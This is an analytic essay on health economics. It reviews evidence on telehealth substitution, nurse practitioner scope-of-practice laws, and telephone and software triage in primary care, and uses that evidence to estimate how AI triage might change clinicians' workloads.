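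A small rise in visits is still possible, since the increases in Israel and in Nakamoto's health systems both lie inside that interval, but a large one is very unlikely. If telemedicine's share of visits was ten percentage points higher in the high-adopting regions, and 88% of the extra telemedicine visits were new, as in Ashwood's data, total visits would have risen by almost 10%. Mafi told UCLA Health, in *Telemedicine has not led to increased use of medical care*, that the result should reassure people worried about costs and sober those who hoped telemedicine would close gaps in access.

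Remote visits within a health system don't seem to create much follow-up work either. The U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Telehealth didn’t increase total Medicare visits, but did drive down post-visit costs* describes a study of more than 30 million Medicare patients, in which care in the 30 days after a telehealth visit cost $82 less than after an in-person one, although slightly more patients came back (16% against 14%). At Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania, patients had fewer later visits after telemedicine, according to *Episode Charges and Subsequent Visits After Telemedicine vs In-Person Care*. Clinics can direct patients who need an examination to in-person visits, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

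### The 30% and 74% figures

The share of telehealth visits that replace other care matters for the US budget because Medicare covers most telehealth only under temporary rules, which now expire at the end of 2027. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of extending them for Congress. According to the Benton Institute's *CBO Responds to Questions About Telemedicine*, the office mainly considers payment rates and whether remote services would replace other care.

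Other organisations attribute a specific share to CBO, but their figures differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *9 health systems* gives 30%. *Multi-System Analysis* (Baker, 2025), the full report behind the American Telemedicine Association's 74%, gives 30% to 50%. CBO told Inside Health Policy in October 2022 that it had not yet concluded whether telehealth adds to care or replaces it. It later estimated that a two-year extension would cost about $2.4 billion. Inside Health Policy reported that lobbyists thought this estimate was low enough to suggest CBO was moving towards the view that telehealth replaces other care.

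Baker calculates the substitution share as one minus the ratio of the change in total visits to the number of virtual visits added. Total visits rose by 0.25 per person between 2019 and 2023, and a share of 74% implies that virtual visits rose by about 0.96. The calculation has no comparison group, so it assumes that total visits would have stayed level without telehealth. If they would have fallen by half a visit per person, or about 5%, then telehealth added 0.75 visits per person, and the share drops to 22%.

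The share also varies between health systems, from 30% to 320%. A share above 100% means that total visits fell. Baker gives a 95% interval of 68% to 80% for the average share, which is hard to reconcile with the report's own interval for the change in total visits. That interval runs from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 1.19, which would allow a share below zero or well above 100%.

The association's members provide telehealth, and nine health systems supplied and checked their own data. They and doctors who bill for remote visits benefit if Congress believes the higher figure, while CBO earns nothing from either answer. In January 2026 the American Medical Association asked for new CBO estimates that would count long-term savings from earlier treatment and fewer hospital stays, according to AAPP's *AMA Seeks New CBO Scoring It Says Would Justify Permanent Telehealth* (2026).

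Even so, 74% may be roughly right for Medicare. Nakamoto and colleagues used essentially the same formula with a proper comparison group and got 83%. *Future of Telehealth*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, raises a more serious objection. It accepts that telehealth mostly replaced visits during the pandemic, but warns that providers may use it differently once they have built their businesses around it.

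### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Who provided the remote care | Share that replaced a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skåne study (in Ellegård and colleagues) | Outside companies | None found |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Outside companies | 12% |
| Ellegård and colleagues | Outside companies | 45% |
| Baker | Patients' own health systems | 74% |
| Nakamoto and colleagues | Patients' own health systems | 83% |
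| Zeltzer and colleagues | Mostly patients' own doctors | About 85% (implied) |

Outside companies offer appointments on top of those at the local practice. In Sweden they also earned a fee for every consultation, so they had good reason to accept patients a practice nurse would have turned away. But a practice that starts offering video calls usually has the same doctors working the same hours.

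Evidence on price supports the same conclusion. When the Swedish fee began, young people gave up online consultations, mostly without making clinic visits instead.

The type of complaint explains only part of the difference between these results. The Swedish results for skin problems and contraception suggest that telehealth adds the most visits when patients would otherwise have seen a nurse or a midwife, or nobody. But the 12% in the American claims and the complete replacement in Sweden were both for respiratory illness, so something else must explain that gap. Plausible explanations include weak matching and differences between the two health systems and the ages of their patients.

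The most important difference for AI is whether clinicians' time was already full. Lee and colleagues point out that most clinicians work fixed schedules, so telehealth didn't necessarily create more appointments. Nakamoto's team also lists limited capacity and weak patient demand among its explanations for the small rise in visits.

A full schedule also changes what a high substitution share means. Suppose a doctor fills all 20 of her daily appointments. She turns five into video calls, and people who would otherwise have stayed at home take all five. None of the calls replaced a visit by the same patient, but her daily total is still 20, so a researcher who counts visits will record complete substitution. The five patients who would have had those appointments wait longer or give up on being seen.

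The hours formula depends on what each patient would otherwise have done. We can't work this out from totals at busy health systems, so 83% may be too high to use in the formula. The Swedish estimate comes closer because it is based on how in-person visits changed when young people made fewer online visits. It could be too low if some of them wanted a clinic appointment and couldn't get one.

### When the online doctor is software

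Every telehealth consultation takes a clinician's time, which limits how many a health system can offer. Telehealth made up about 4.5% of US health care visits in 2021 and 2022 and 4.8% in 2023, according to *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024* describes a similar plateau, at 4% to 6% from 2022 onward. Staff time is only part of the reason for the plateau, since some patients prefer to be seen in person. But companies that could recruit more doctors grew much faster. Kry and its American counterpart Teladoc were doubling their consultations every year even before the pandemic.

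AI triage software can talk to every patient who wants it without recruiting more clinicians. It is available at any hour and often free, the same conditions that produced so much new use in Sweden. The reassuring American totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people will use it. For a product open to everyone, the estimates from outside companies are a better guide, but even they may be too low because those services had to find a doctor for each conversation.

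Clinicians still have limited time for the patients whom AI triage refers to them. For example, a practice might fill 400 appointments a week and have a waiting list. Its patients have 500 conversations a week with AI triage, 100 of which end in a referral to the practice. If 12% of the conversations replace a request for an appointment, the practice receives 60 fewer direct requests but 100 more referrals, so the waiting list grows by 40 a week. If 45% do, it receives 225 fewer direct requests, and the list shrinks by 125 a week.

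The practice provides 400 appointments a week in both cases until the list runs out, so an evaluation that counted only visits would show no change in either. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to track waiting times, or observe what patients do when they lose the service or have to start paying for it.

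## What happened to doctors when nurse practitioners could do more

Telehealth changed how patients reached a doctor, but a doctor still did the work. AI triage that advises or treats patients on its own would shift some of that work to much cheaper software. The closest precedent is the nurse practitioner (NP), who trains for about half as long as a doctor and earns about half as much. Thirty American states now give NPs full practice authority, which lets them diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's oversight, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports the policy. The states changed their laws in different years, so economists can compare doctors' jobs and pay in states that had made the change with those in states that hadn't.

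### How a cheaper provider affects doctors

In a state without full practice authority, hiring an NP also means paying for part of a physician's time. Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and the Healthcare Labor Market*, put this into a model. If an NP earns w, a physician earns W, and one physician can oversee α NPs, the full cost of an NP is

w + W ÷ α

Full practice authority removes the cost of having a doctor oversee a nurse practitioner (NP). If one family doctor can oversee ten NPs, then at HRSA's average earnings an NP costs $148,100 with oversight and $120,000 without it. Employers should want more NPs when each costs 19% less.

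The effect on doctors is harder to predict. They lose the work of overseeing NPs, which in this example is a tenth of a post per NP, but they can spend that time with patients. Employers may then hire NPs in place of doctors, making NPs a substitute, or the extra NPs may find more patients who need a doctor, making them a complement.

The laws could also change where NPs work. Physician oversight is easy to arrange in a hospital, harder in a small clinic, and hardest for an NP who wants to open a practice alone. The laws could either raise or lower the number of NPs. Independence may attract people to the profession, but some states added requirements along with it. Connecticut, for example, makes NPs work under a physician for at least three years and 2,000 hours before they can practice independently.

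Physician oversight of NPs plays the same role in this model as review time does in AI triage, because in both cases a cheaper provider takes up some of a more expensive one's hours.

### Jobs and pay after the laws changed

Nine states granted nurse practitioners full practice authority between 2013 and 2017. Dillender and colleagues compared these states with states that kept their restrictions, using job advertisements from about 40,000 online job boards and the American Community Survey, a yearly government survey of 1% of the population.

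| Outcome | Change after full practice authority |
|---|---|
| Job postings for NPs | None for almost two years, then up about 30% |
| Job postings for primary care physicians | No clear change |
| Full-time earnings of NPs | Up about 6% at first and 7% later |
| Full-time earnings of physicians | No clear change |
| Number of NPs | No clear change |
| Hours worked per NP | Up about 5% from the third year |
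| Share of NPs who are self-employed | Up 1.8 percentage points, from a rate of about 3% |

Employers wanted many more NPs but could find few. A nurse needs a master's degree and further clinical training to become an NP, which takes years, and 86% of existing NPs already worked full-time. Some part-time NPs took full-time work, but the study found no sign that NPs moved in from other states or returned from career breaks. Much of the new demand therefore raised NPs' pay.

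In the first version of the paper, from January 2022, Dillender and colleagues reported no evidence that the laws had raised NP employment. The current version, revised in December 2023, reports a mild increase because it also counts hours. Its estimate of the number of NPs is imprecise, so a small rise in headcount remains possible.

The finding on physicians' pay is weaker than it looks. The survey groups family doctors with other physicians, including surgeons. It also masks the incomes of the highest earners, so the researchers had to leave out 29% of physicians. Family doctors could have lost some income without any visible change in the average. The job postings are better evidence because they cover primary care physicians separately.

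Access probably improved less than lawmakers had hoped. Job postings for NPs rose by similar proportions in counties with an official shortage of health workers and in other counties, so demand didn't grow faster in the places that most lacked doctors. Some NPs seem to have moved from hospitals to outpatient clinics, where they are more likely to provide primary care, but the survey doesn't record what care they gave.

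Two newer studies agree with these results. Bhai and Mitchell (2025), in *New evidence on the labor market effects of scope of practice laws*, also found that NPs' earnings rose while physicians' earnings did not change. They used the same survey over the same decade, so this is mostly a check on the method, but they also found no change in what Medicare paid physicians. Smith and Markowitz (2025), in *Nurse practitioner oversight ratios and labor market outcomes*, studied a milder reform, in which New York, Nevada and Pennsylvania ended limits on how many NPs one physician may supervise. The supply of NPs barely changed. They also looked at wages and hours in New York and found no change.

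An older study, *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016), looked mainly at earlier laws. As Dillender and colleagues summarise it, physicians' earnings did fall, while NPs' earnings rose and the price of a routine check-up for a child fell by 3% to 16%. Perry (2009) also found lower earnings for physicians. The findings may differ because the later laws took effect while the Affordable Care Act was extending health insurance to millions of people, which may have created enough new patients for both professions. If so, NPs can reduce doctors' pay, but only when patients are not plentiful.

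### Whether patients saw doctors less

*The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) uses a national survey of patients to compare 14 states that granted nurse practitioners (NPs) full practice authority between 2010 and 2019 with nearby states that hadn't. People with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to NPs, a rise of 46%, and 0.02 fewer to primary care physicians. These figures imply that about 7% of the additional NP visits replaced a visit to a doctor, less than the 12% that Ashwood and colleagues found for online doctors. Healthier people didn't clearly change their visits to either profession.

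The 7% figure is rough because patients sometimes report seeing a doctor when they saw an NP, and the survey groups NPs with other nurses. The share may also have grown over time, since visits to physicians rose at first, fell later, and were still falling in a longer follow-up.

Some of the new visits led to more diagnoses of diabetes and heart disease among the sicker patients, and of arthritis among the others. Ahn couldn't tell how many of the diagnoses were correct. A person with newly diagnosed diabetes needs tests, prescriptions and check-ups for life, so such visits can add to doctors' work years later. Among people with fewer than three conditions, self-rated physical health fell by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, too little to matter clinically. Emergency visits rose slightly, whereas an earlier study by Traczynski and Udalova found that they fell.

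### NPs and physicians in the emergency department

An NP's lower wage may not save money if the NP's patients need more care later. The best test comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. It gave its NPs full practice authority in December 2016. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied 1.1 million daytime visits made to 44 VHA emergency departments over the next three years.

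Departments gave NPs younger and healthier patients than they gave physicians, which skews a simple comparison in the NPs' favor. NPs' patients stayed 120 minutes on average and cost $813, against 175 minutes and $978 for physicians' patients. To get round this, Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at similar times, when different numbers of NPs were working. Departments set their rotas months in advance, so the number of NPs on duty is unrelated to who falls ill that day, but it strongly affects a patient's chance of seeing one. The patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics were almost identical however many NPs were on duty.

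Measured this way, NPs did worse on average:

- Their patients stayed 11% longer, or about 18 minutes.
- Emergency care cost 7% more, or $66 a visit.
- Preventable hospitalisations in the following 30 days were 20% higher. These are admissions for conditions such as asthma and diabetes that good outpatient care can usually keep under control. The rise was 0.25 percentage points, or one extra admission for every 400 patients.

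There was no clear difference in deaths within 30 days between patients treated by NPs and those treated by doctors. NPs ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often, which explains part of the extra time and cost of their care. The differences in cost and length of stay were smaller between NPs and doctors who had seen more patients with the same condition, but the gap in preventable hospitalisations did not shrink with experience.

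The difference in cost was smaller for simple cases. NPs' care cost 12% more than physicians' for the quarter of patients with the most other illnesses, and 25% more for the 5% with the most severe conditions. NPs' patients had more preventable hospitalisations in the simpler groups, but there was no significant difference in the quarter with the most other illnesses. Among the most severe 5%, NPs' patients had fewer, but NPs had admitted far more of these patients to hospital initially. A triage system that sent only simple cases to NPs would therefore limit the extra spending, but wouldn't necessarily close the gap in quality.

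Chan and Chen also calculated that if the VHA gave a quarter of its emergency patients to NPs instead of physicians, it would spend $197 million more a year on care and save about $68 million in wages, for a net cost of $129 million. If it chose the least complex quarter of patients, the net cost would be about a fifth as large.

There are large differences within each profession behind these averages. If we picked one NP and one physician at random, the NP would be more productive up to 38% of the time. The difference in medical spending between a good and a mediocre member of the same profession (the 75th and 25th percentiles) is around $900,000 a year, about three times the average difference between NPs and physicians. Yet clinicians' pay and patient assignments at the VHA barely reflected their productivity. A hospital might gain more by learning which of its clinicians do well than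 by replacing one profession with the other.

### Primary care gives a different result

In the same health system, NPs did at least as well as doctors in primary care. *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2025) measured how often each VHA primary care provider's patients later needed hospital or emergency care. It followed 802,777 men for three years after clinics had assigned them to whichever provider had room, which makes the assignment close to random. Physicians were about 0.1 standard deviations less effective than NPs and physician assistants. With a physician, that means roughly one more patient in 900 had an avoidable hospital admission over the three years.

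The researchers suggest that the Veterans Health Administration may have picked unusually good nurse practitioners (NPs) to lead primary care teams. Chan and Chen also object that the study ended in early 2017, so most of its NPs had worked under some physician oversight. But Currie and Zhang say these NPs had full authority to diagnose and prescribe.

Hebert, Douglas and colleagues (2020) studied about 806,000 veterans whose primary care doctor left the VHA between 2010 and 2012. The VHA reassigned some of them to another physician and others to an NP. According to the Cato Institute, the two groups had similar costs and outcomes, and the NPs' patients went into hospital less often. The same question of oversight applies to this study. The institute also cites a September 2025 study of 22 states, which does concern independent NPs. It found that full practice authority reduced avoidable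 hospitalisations for diabetes and other chronic conditions, though some of the improvement may have come from patients who previously saw no clinician.

The evidence suggests that NPs can match physicians in routine primary care but do worse on average in emergency departments, where staff must judge unfamiliar patients quickly. A patient's first contact with AI triage partly resembles both settings. Most problems are minor, as in primary care, but there is no long relationship with the patient, and the software must recognise the rare emergency.

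### How the two professions read the evidence

The American Medical Association (AMA) cites the emergency department study to support its campaign against independent practice by NPs. O'Reilly's article for the association, *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, contrasts the 10,000 to 16,000 hours of clinical training that physicians complete with the 500 to 720 hours that NPs do. In 2026, the AMA worked with more than 40 medical associations to defeat bills that would have widened other professions' scope of practice, and it has committed $1 million a year to that effort.

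Nursing organisations rejected the study when it first appeared. Brooks (2023), in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, reports their complaints that it covered only 156 NPs in one work setting and had not been peer reviewed. Brooks also describes it as a study of a single emergency department, but it covered 44. Chan and Chen got similar results when they widened the sample to 110 departments and 491 NPs. The American Economic Review, a leading peer-reviewed journal, published the study in 2026. The organisations are right that the results may not apply outside emergency care, and Chan agrees.

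The AMA's conclusion that physicians should lead every team also goes further than the study does. Chan and Chen compared NPs with physicians, not supervised NPs with unsupervised ones, so their results don't show whether supervision would have prevented any of the extra hospitalisations. In Smith's AMA interview, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, Chan says future research should test whether supervision, training or decision support narrows the gap. AI could provide decision support, so the same software that competes with NPs for simple cases might make them better at harder ones.

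### Whether employers replaced doctors

Chan told the AMA that health systems know exactly what they pay their staff but may track the later costs of care less closely, especially when an insurer reimburses them for a patient who comes back. Hiring an NP at half a physician's wage can look like a saving to these systems even if total spending goes up.

On individual shifts, NPs take physicians' places. The VHA's emergency departments had fewer physicians on duty on days when more NPs were working. Across the country, NPs saw 13% of emergency patients in 2019, and almost half of those patients saw no physician. Neither fact shows that any physician lost a job, because a department can use NPs to treat more patients or to fill shifts it can't otherwise staff.

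If employers had given many departing doctors' posts to NPs after the new laws, job postings for primary care physicians should have fallen as those for NPs rose. Dillender and colleagues found no clear fall. But their method compares states with one another, so it would miss a gradual shift from doctors to NPs in hospitals in every state. The United States had about 200,000 full-time-equivalent NPs by 2017, and their numbers were growing quickly in states with and without full practice authority.

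Private-equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, have a particularly strong reason to cut wage costs quickly. The job-posting study didn't compare employers by owner, and the VHA is a government agency, so we can't tell from this evidence whether private-equity owners replaced more doctors than other owners did.

### Why software may have a larger effect

The new laws added too little nurse practitioner (NP) time to show how abundant, cheap care would affect doctors. The United States has about a third as many NPs as doctors, and the laws raised NPs' hours by about 5%. Even if every extra NP hour had replaced an hour of a doctor's work, doctors would have lost less than 2% of their hours.

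The loss could have been larger in primary care, which employs about a third of each profession. The share of NPs in outpatient centres rose by 3.2 percentage points. If all of that increase were new primary care staff, NP hours in primary care would have grown by about 15%, and primary care doctors would have lost at most 5% of their hours. A loss that small would be very hard to find in a survey that combines family doctors with surgeons. Physicians' stable pay is therefore consistent with NPs being close substitutes for them. The steady job postings are stronger evidence against close substitution, though they reflect only a few years of hiring.

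The scarcity of NPs limited their effect on doctors, and software is not scarce in the same way. The elasticity of supply measures this difference as the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. Suppose employers want 30% more of a service at its current price, but 1% less for each 1% rise in price. If the elasticity of supply is 0.2, the price rises by 25% and employers get only 5% more. If suppliers can provide any amount at the current price, employers get the full 30%. NPs were closer to the first case because they take years to train, while AI triage is closer to the second because a company can run another thousand conversations by adding computing power.

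Even if only a small share of contacts replace a doctor's appointment, a large number of contacts can take away a lot of doctors' work. At Ahn's 7%, an extra 100 contacts a week would replace seven appointments, and an extra 2,000 would replace 140, more than a third of the appointments at a practice that offers 400 a week. The practice would get some of that work back through referrals and new diagnoses.

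Clinician review would limit this growth. If each contact needs two minutes of review, a doctor working 40 hours a week on review alone can check 1,200 contacts. This limit resembles the oversight ratios that New York, Nevada and Pennsylvania abolished for NPs. Abolishing those ratios barely changed the supply of NPs, probably because too few people were qualified to do the job. With software, reviewing clinicians may be the only thing in short supply, so removing the review requirement could increase the number of contacts enormously.

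Software is also a less complete substitute for a doctor than an NP, who can listen to a patient's chest, take a throat swab and stitch a wound. Its effects will probably be greatest for work that clinicians already do by phone or video. The effects may also take time to appear. Employers waited about two years after the law changed to advertise for more NPs, so steady hiring of doctors in the first year or two of AI triage would be weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

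## Whether sorting patients by phone or software reduces clinicians' work

Long before AI triage, British general practices had nurses and doctors phone patients back to decide who needed an appointment. Each call takes clinician time, which the practice gets back only if the call settles the problem without a visit to the doctor. Even if it doesn't, the practice can save money if the patient then sees someone who costs less than a doctor.

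The hours formula becomes simpler in this case. Everyone who phones has asked for an appointment, so s equals one, and the length of the call takes the place of the review time q. Triage saves clinician time only if

q < (1 − r) × t

If a call takes four minutes and a visit takes 9.6 minutes, for example, calls have to cut the time clinicians would have spent on visits by at least 42% to avoid adding to their workload.

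### The ESTEEM trial

*Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) reports the ESTEEM trial, which randomly assigned 42 practices around Bristol, Exeter, Norwich and Warwick to one of three ways of handling phone requests for a same-day GP appointment. In 13 practices, a GP phoned the patient back, usually within two hours. In 15, a nurse phoned back, using decision-support software. The other 14 carried on as before.

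The trial enrolled 20,990 patients, and the researchers counted the contacts that 16,211 of them had with primary care and emergency departments over the next 28 days. The minutes in the table come from a companion analysis by Holt and colleagues. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK* (Park, Lee and Wallace, 2025), a review of 20 British studies, summarises that analysis.

| Average per patient | Usual care | GP triage | Nurse triage |
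|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts over 28 days | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Clinician minutes on the day of the request | 9.6 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| Cost of the triage call | None | £13.01 | £6.83 |
| Cost of other GP contacts | £66.39 | £51.66 | £57.25 |
| Cost of other nurse contacts | £3.39 | £4.51 | £5.46 |
| Cost of care outside the practice | £5.63 | £6.03 | £6.14 |
| Total cost over 28 days | £75.41 | £75.21 | £75.68 |

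After adjustment for differences between the groups, GP triage raised the number of contacts by 33% and nurse triage by 48%. These increases overstate the extra work, because a phone call is shorter than a visit. GPs who did triage saw patients in person 39% less often but made about ten times as many phone calls.

Triage saved no time because the calls took longer than the contact they replaced. GPs' calls lasted four minutes on average and cut other contact by about a third compared with usual care, to 6.3 minutes per patient, but a 42% cut was needed to offset the time spent on the calls. Nurses' calls lasted 6.6 minutes and cut other contact by only 15%, when a 69% cut was needed. In the 28 days after the call, 21% of patients phoned by a GP needed no further care, compared with 8% of those phoned by a nurse.

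Nurse triage did relieve GPs, who had 20% fewer face-to-face contacts. An earlier study in York, also in Park's review, similarly found that nurse triage saved 2.45 minutes of GP time per patient but added 1.7 minutes to GP and nurse time combined, so nurses must have spent about 4.2 more minutes. That pays for itself if a minute of GP time costs at least 1.7 times as much as a minute of nurse time. Total costs in York rose by £1.48 per patient, a difference that could be due to chance.

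A practice that is short of doctors might accept this exchange if it has nurses to spare, but many don't. Of the twelve practices that withdrew from ESTEEM after learning which arrangement they had been assigned, ten had been assigned nurse triage. Campbell and colleagues think these practices realised only then how much nurse time nurse triage would take every day.

The trial may understate what experienced practices can achieve, since the practices in it had only four weeks to get used to triage before the count began. Patients in the triage groups didn't go to emergency departments more often, but the trial was too small to rule out differences in safety.

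### If software made the call

Software would make the triage call almost free. If it sorted patients exactly as well as the GPs in ESTEEM did, removing the £13.01 for the call would cut the total cost per patient to about £62, 17% less than usual care. Clinicians would spend 34% less time on the day of the request. If the software sorted patients only as well as the nurses did, the cost would fall by 9% and the time by 15%.

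The nurses' results are probably the better guide to AI triage. A GP on the phone can prescribe, which advice-only software can't do, and the nurses were already working through questions from a computer program. Their 15% saving amounts to 1.4 minutes per patient, so a clinician who spent two minutes reviewing each case would use up more than the time saved. With the same review, a system that matched the GPs could still save 14%.

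New users would also reduce these savings, and ESTEEM did not count them because it included only people who had already phoned for an appointment. Suppose each new user takes about four minutes of clinician time, half as much as a patient who had asked for an appointment. If patients were sorted as well as nurses sort them, one new user for every three existing requests would cancel the saving.

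Patients seem likely to use online services heavily. Online consultation requests to English practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026). The rise shows how quickly patients can move to a new way of contacting their doctor, but it doesn't measure new use, because many of the requests must have replaced phone calls. Not all of the systems use AI.

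### Shorter waits without fewer hours

Some English practices went further than ESTEEM and made every patient speak to a GP by phone before getting an appointment. Newbould, Abel and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice*, studied 147 practices that adopted this "telephone first" approach with help from the companies Doctor First and GP Access.

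Patients' ratings of how long they waited to be seen or spoken to improved by 20 points on a 100-point scale relative to other English practices, a very large change, and they improved in essentially every practice. But the doctors didn't work less. In the 59 practices with data on consultations, face-to-face visits fell by 38%, phone consultations rose twelvefold in the average practice, and the total time GPs spent consulting rose by about 8% (95% interval: a 1% fall to a 17% rise). There were no comparison practices for the change in consulting time. After the initial change, consulting time kept growing by about 5% a year.

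Waits can shorten without saving clinicians any hours because a wait ends at the first contact. If a GP phones every patient back the same day, nobody waits long to speak to someone, even if half of them then have to come in. A practice can also shorten waits by changing how it books appointments or by reducing its backlog, with the same staff working the same hours. The shorter phone queues in the Sussex trial of the NHS App's triage tool likewise don't by themselves show that clinicians saved any hours.

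The model's estimates also vary widely between practices, from a 35% fall in consulting time to a 79% rise. Interviews with ESTEEM staff suggest that staffing levels are one reason. Staff felt that triage worked well in practices with enough people, but felt overwhelmed by the calls in those with too few. A health system could easily be disappointed if it expected every practice to match a successful pilot site.

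In Newbould's survey of patients who had received a call, half said the GP had asked them to come in. About 24% got a prescription by phone, and 17% got only advice. The review *Uses of Virtual Care in Primary Care* cites a Danish study in which about 40% of calls to GPs led to a visit. Given the call and visit lengths from ESTEEM, either rate should save doctors some time. The English doctors' hours rose instead, which suggests that easier access brought in more requests, or that the patients who still came in had more complicated problems.

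NHS England had repeated claims that telephone first cut emergency department use by 20% and saved about £100,000 per practice. The data came from the companies that sold the service. Newbould and colleagues found no immediate change in emergency visits, though visits later grew 2% a year more slowly. Hospital admissions rose by 2%, and the total cost of hospital care rose slightly.

### Advice from outside the practice

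A practice controls its own appointments, so it can make patients speak to a nurse before they get one. A national phone line mostly gives advice, which callers can ignore. England has had two such lines, NHS Direct and its successor, NHS 111.

One of the trials in Park's review compared NHS Direct's nurses with practice nurses at three sites in York, for 4,703 patients who had asked their practice for a same-day appointment. NHS Direct's nurses settled fewer calls and sent more patients to a GP. Each of their patients took 7.6 minutes longer and cost £2.88 more. These nurses worked in a distant call centre and followed a computer program, so their work was closer to AI triage than that of a practice nurse, who can offer to see the patient herself. The result therefore isn't encouraging for software that is separate from the practice.

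A study of almost two million patients in London, which Park and colleagues also describe, found that callers to NHS 111 followed its advice in 49% of cases. They were most likely to comply when the line recommended self-care with no further contact. Compliance was 43% among those sent to an emergency department and 35% among those sent to primary or community care. An evaluation that counted every recommendation as a diverted patient would therefore badly overstate the effect.

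Some callers were right to ignore the advice they received. In Yorkshire and the Humber, 11% of the adults whom NHS 111 had directed to self-care or primary care went to an emergency department instead. Staff there classed 88% of them as urgent and admitted 37%, or about 107,000 admissions. Some of these patients may have got worse after the call, but the advice to many was probably not urgent enough. The advice was also sometimes too urgent, since 9% of the people sent to an emergency department or by ambulance turned out not to be urgent cases.

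Phone triage can redirect people on a large scale when they trust it. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* reports on a service for children, using feedback from 606 patients. Of those who had planned to go to an emergency department, 52% followed advice not to. Of those who had planned something else, 18% followed advice to go. Because most callers had planned an emergency visit, the service avoided about seven visits for each one it added. These figures rely on what people said they would have done, and satisfied callers may have been more likely to respond.

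### What symptom checkers change

Symptom checkers sort patients without a nurse. In a pilot at a British GP surgery, patients in the waiting room tried one called Ada, made by Ada Health. *Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment* reports that 86% of 494 patients said using it wouldn't have changed their plans. About 9% would have chosen self-care or a pharmacy instead of the GP, and 1% would have gone to an emergency department. People already in the waiting room are hard to dissuade, so the software might redirect more patients if they used it at home.

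Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, followed people who used Ada at home through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network. Before and after the assessment, 1,470 adults reported in the app what they planned to do. The researchers then used medical records and an email survey to find out what 721 of them did.

| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | Actually used |
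|---|---|---|
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | – |

About 93% of these people saw a clinician. Specialists probably saved some time, as many patients who had planned to see one went to a primary care doctor instead. In England, where patients usually need a GP's referral to see a specialist, this saving would be much smaller. Primary care and emergency doctors became busier, if the plans are a fair guide to what people would otherwise have done. Cotte and colleagues' figures show a rise in emergency visits, although they write in their discussion that these visits fell. Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 went elsewhere, while 93 other people, who had planned something else or had no plan, went to emergency care.

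Some of that extra emergency work was useful. Doctors who reviewed the records judged 72% of the emergency visits appropriate, and more than half of the appropriate visits were by patients who hadn't intended to go. These patients may have got worse and gone even without the software, and the study had no control group to rule this out.

The 93% figure is also too high for users in general. To join the study, people had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which mainly appeals to those who want to see one, and visits are easier to trace than cases where people stayed at home. The share who saw a clinician would be 46% if every participant the researchers lost track of had stayed at home, and 97% if all of them had seen one.

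Ada's own recommendations are a better guide to how much work it could save. Of the 16,158 people who completed an assessment through the app, it advised only 15% to manage without a doctor. The proportion who planned to do so rose from 13.7% before the assessment to 16.9% after it. Even if everyone had carried out their plans, the proportion managing without a doctor would have risen by about three percentage points.

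The booking links in Ada's app may have mattered more than its medical advice. Doctors rated 30% of patients' original plans as appropriate, and 35% of the plans patients made after reading Ada's report. The app then showed buttons for booking a suitable appointment, and 64% of the care patients finally received was appropriate. A health system might get much of this benefit from a well-designed booking page.

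The study also found that only 45% of patients did what they had said they would do after the assessment, so plans are a poor guide to behaviour. Yet *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that experiments on symptom assessment with chatbots relied largely on what people intended to do.

There is even less evidence from ordinary English practices. Practices already use products such as Rapid Health's Smart Triage, but Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, none of which used data from real patients in routine general practice. Nineteen took place in hospitals or emergency departments and the other three used written cases or interviews, so they cannot show whether AI triage shortens a GP's working day.

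### How triage errors become work

Designers of triage software have good reason to make it cautious, because a missed heart attack is far worse than a wasted visit. In a companion study of the Portuguese app, *Appropriateness and Utility of a Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors judged the advice inappropriate in about 9% of cases, and in all of them it was too cautious. But caution takes up clinicians' time, because patients with minor problems vastly outnumber those with emergencies.

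*Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared four symptom checkers (Ada, Symptomate, Healthily and one from Babylon) with four British GPs on 51 written cases, 14 of which were emergencies. Two people without medical training entered the cases into the checkers in late 2022, and the products have probably changed since. The checkers recognised 77% of the emergencies and the GPs 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. The checkers sent 17% of the other cases to emergency care, compared with 8% for the GPs.

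The difference looks modest until we apply it to a realistic mix of patients. Suppose 1,000 people use triage and 50 of them have an emergency:

- The checkers would send about 159 people to emergency care unnecessarily and miss about 12 emergencies.
- The GPs would send about 77 people unnecessarily and miss about 7.

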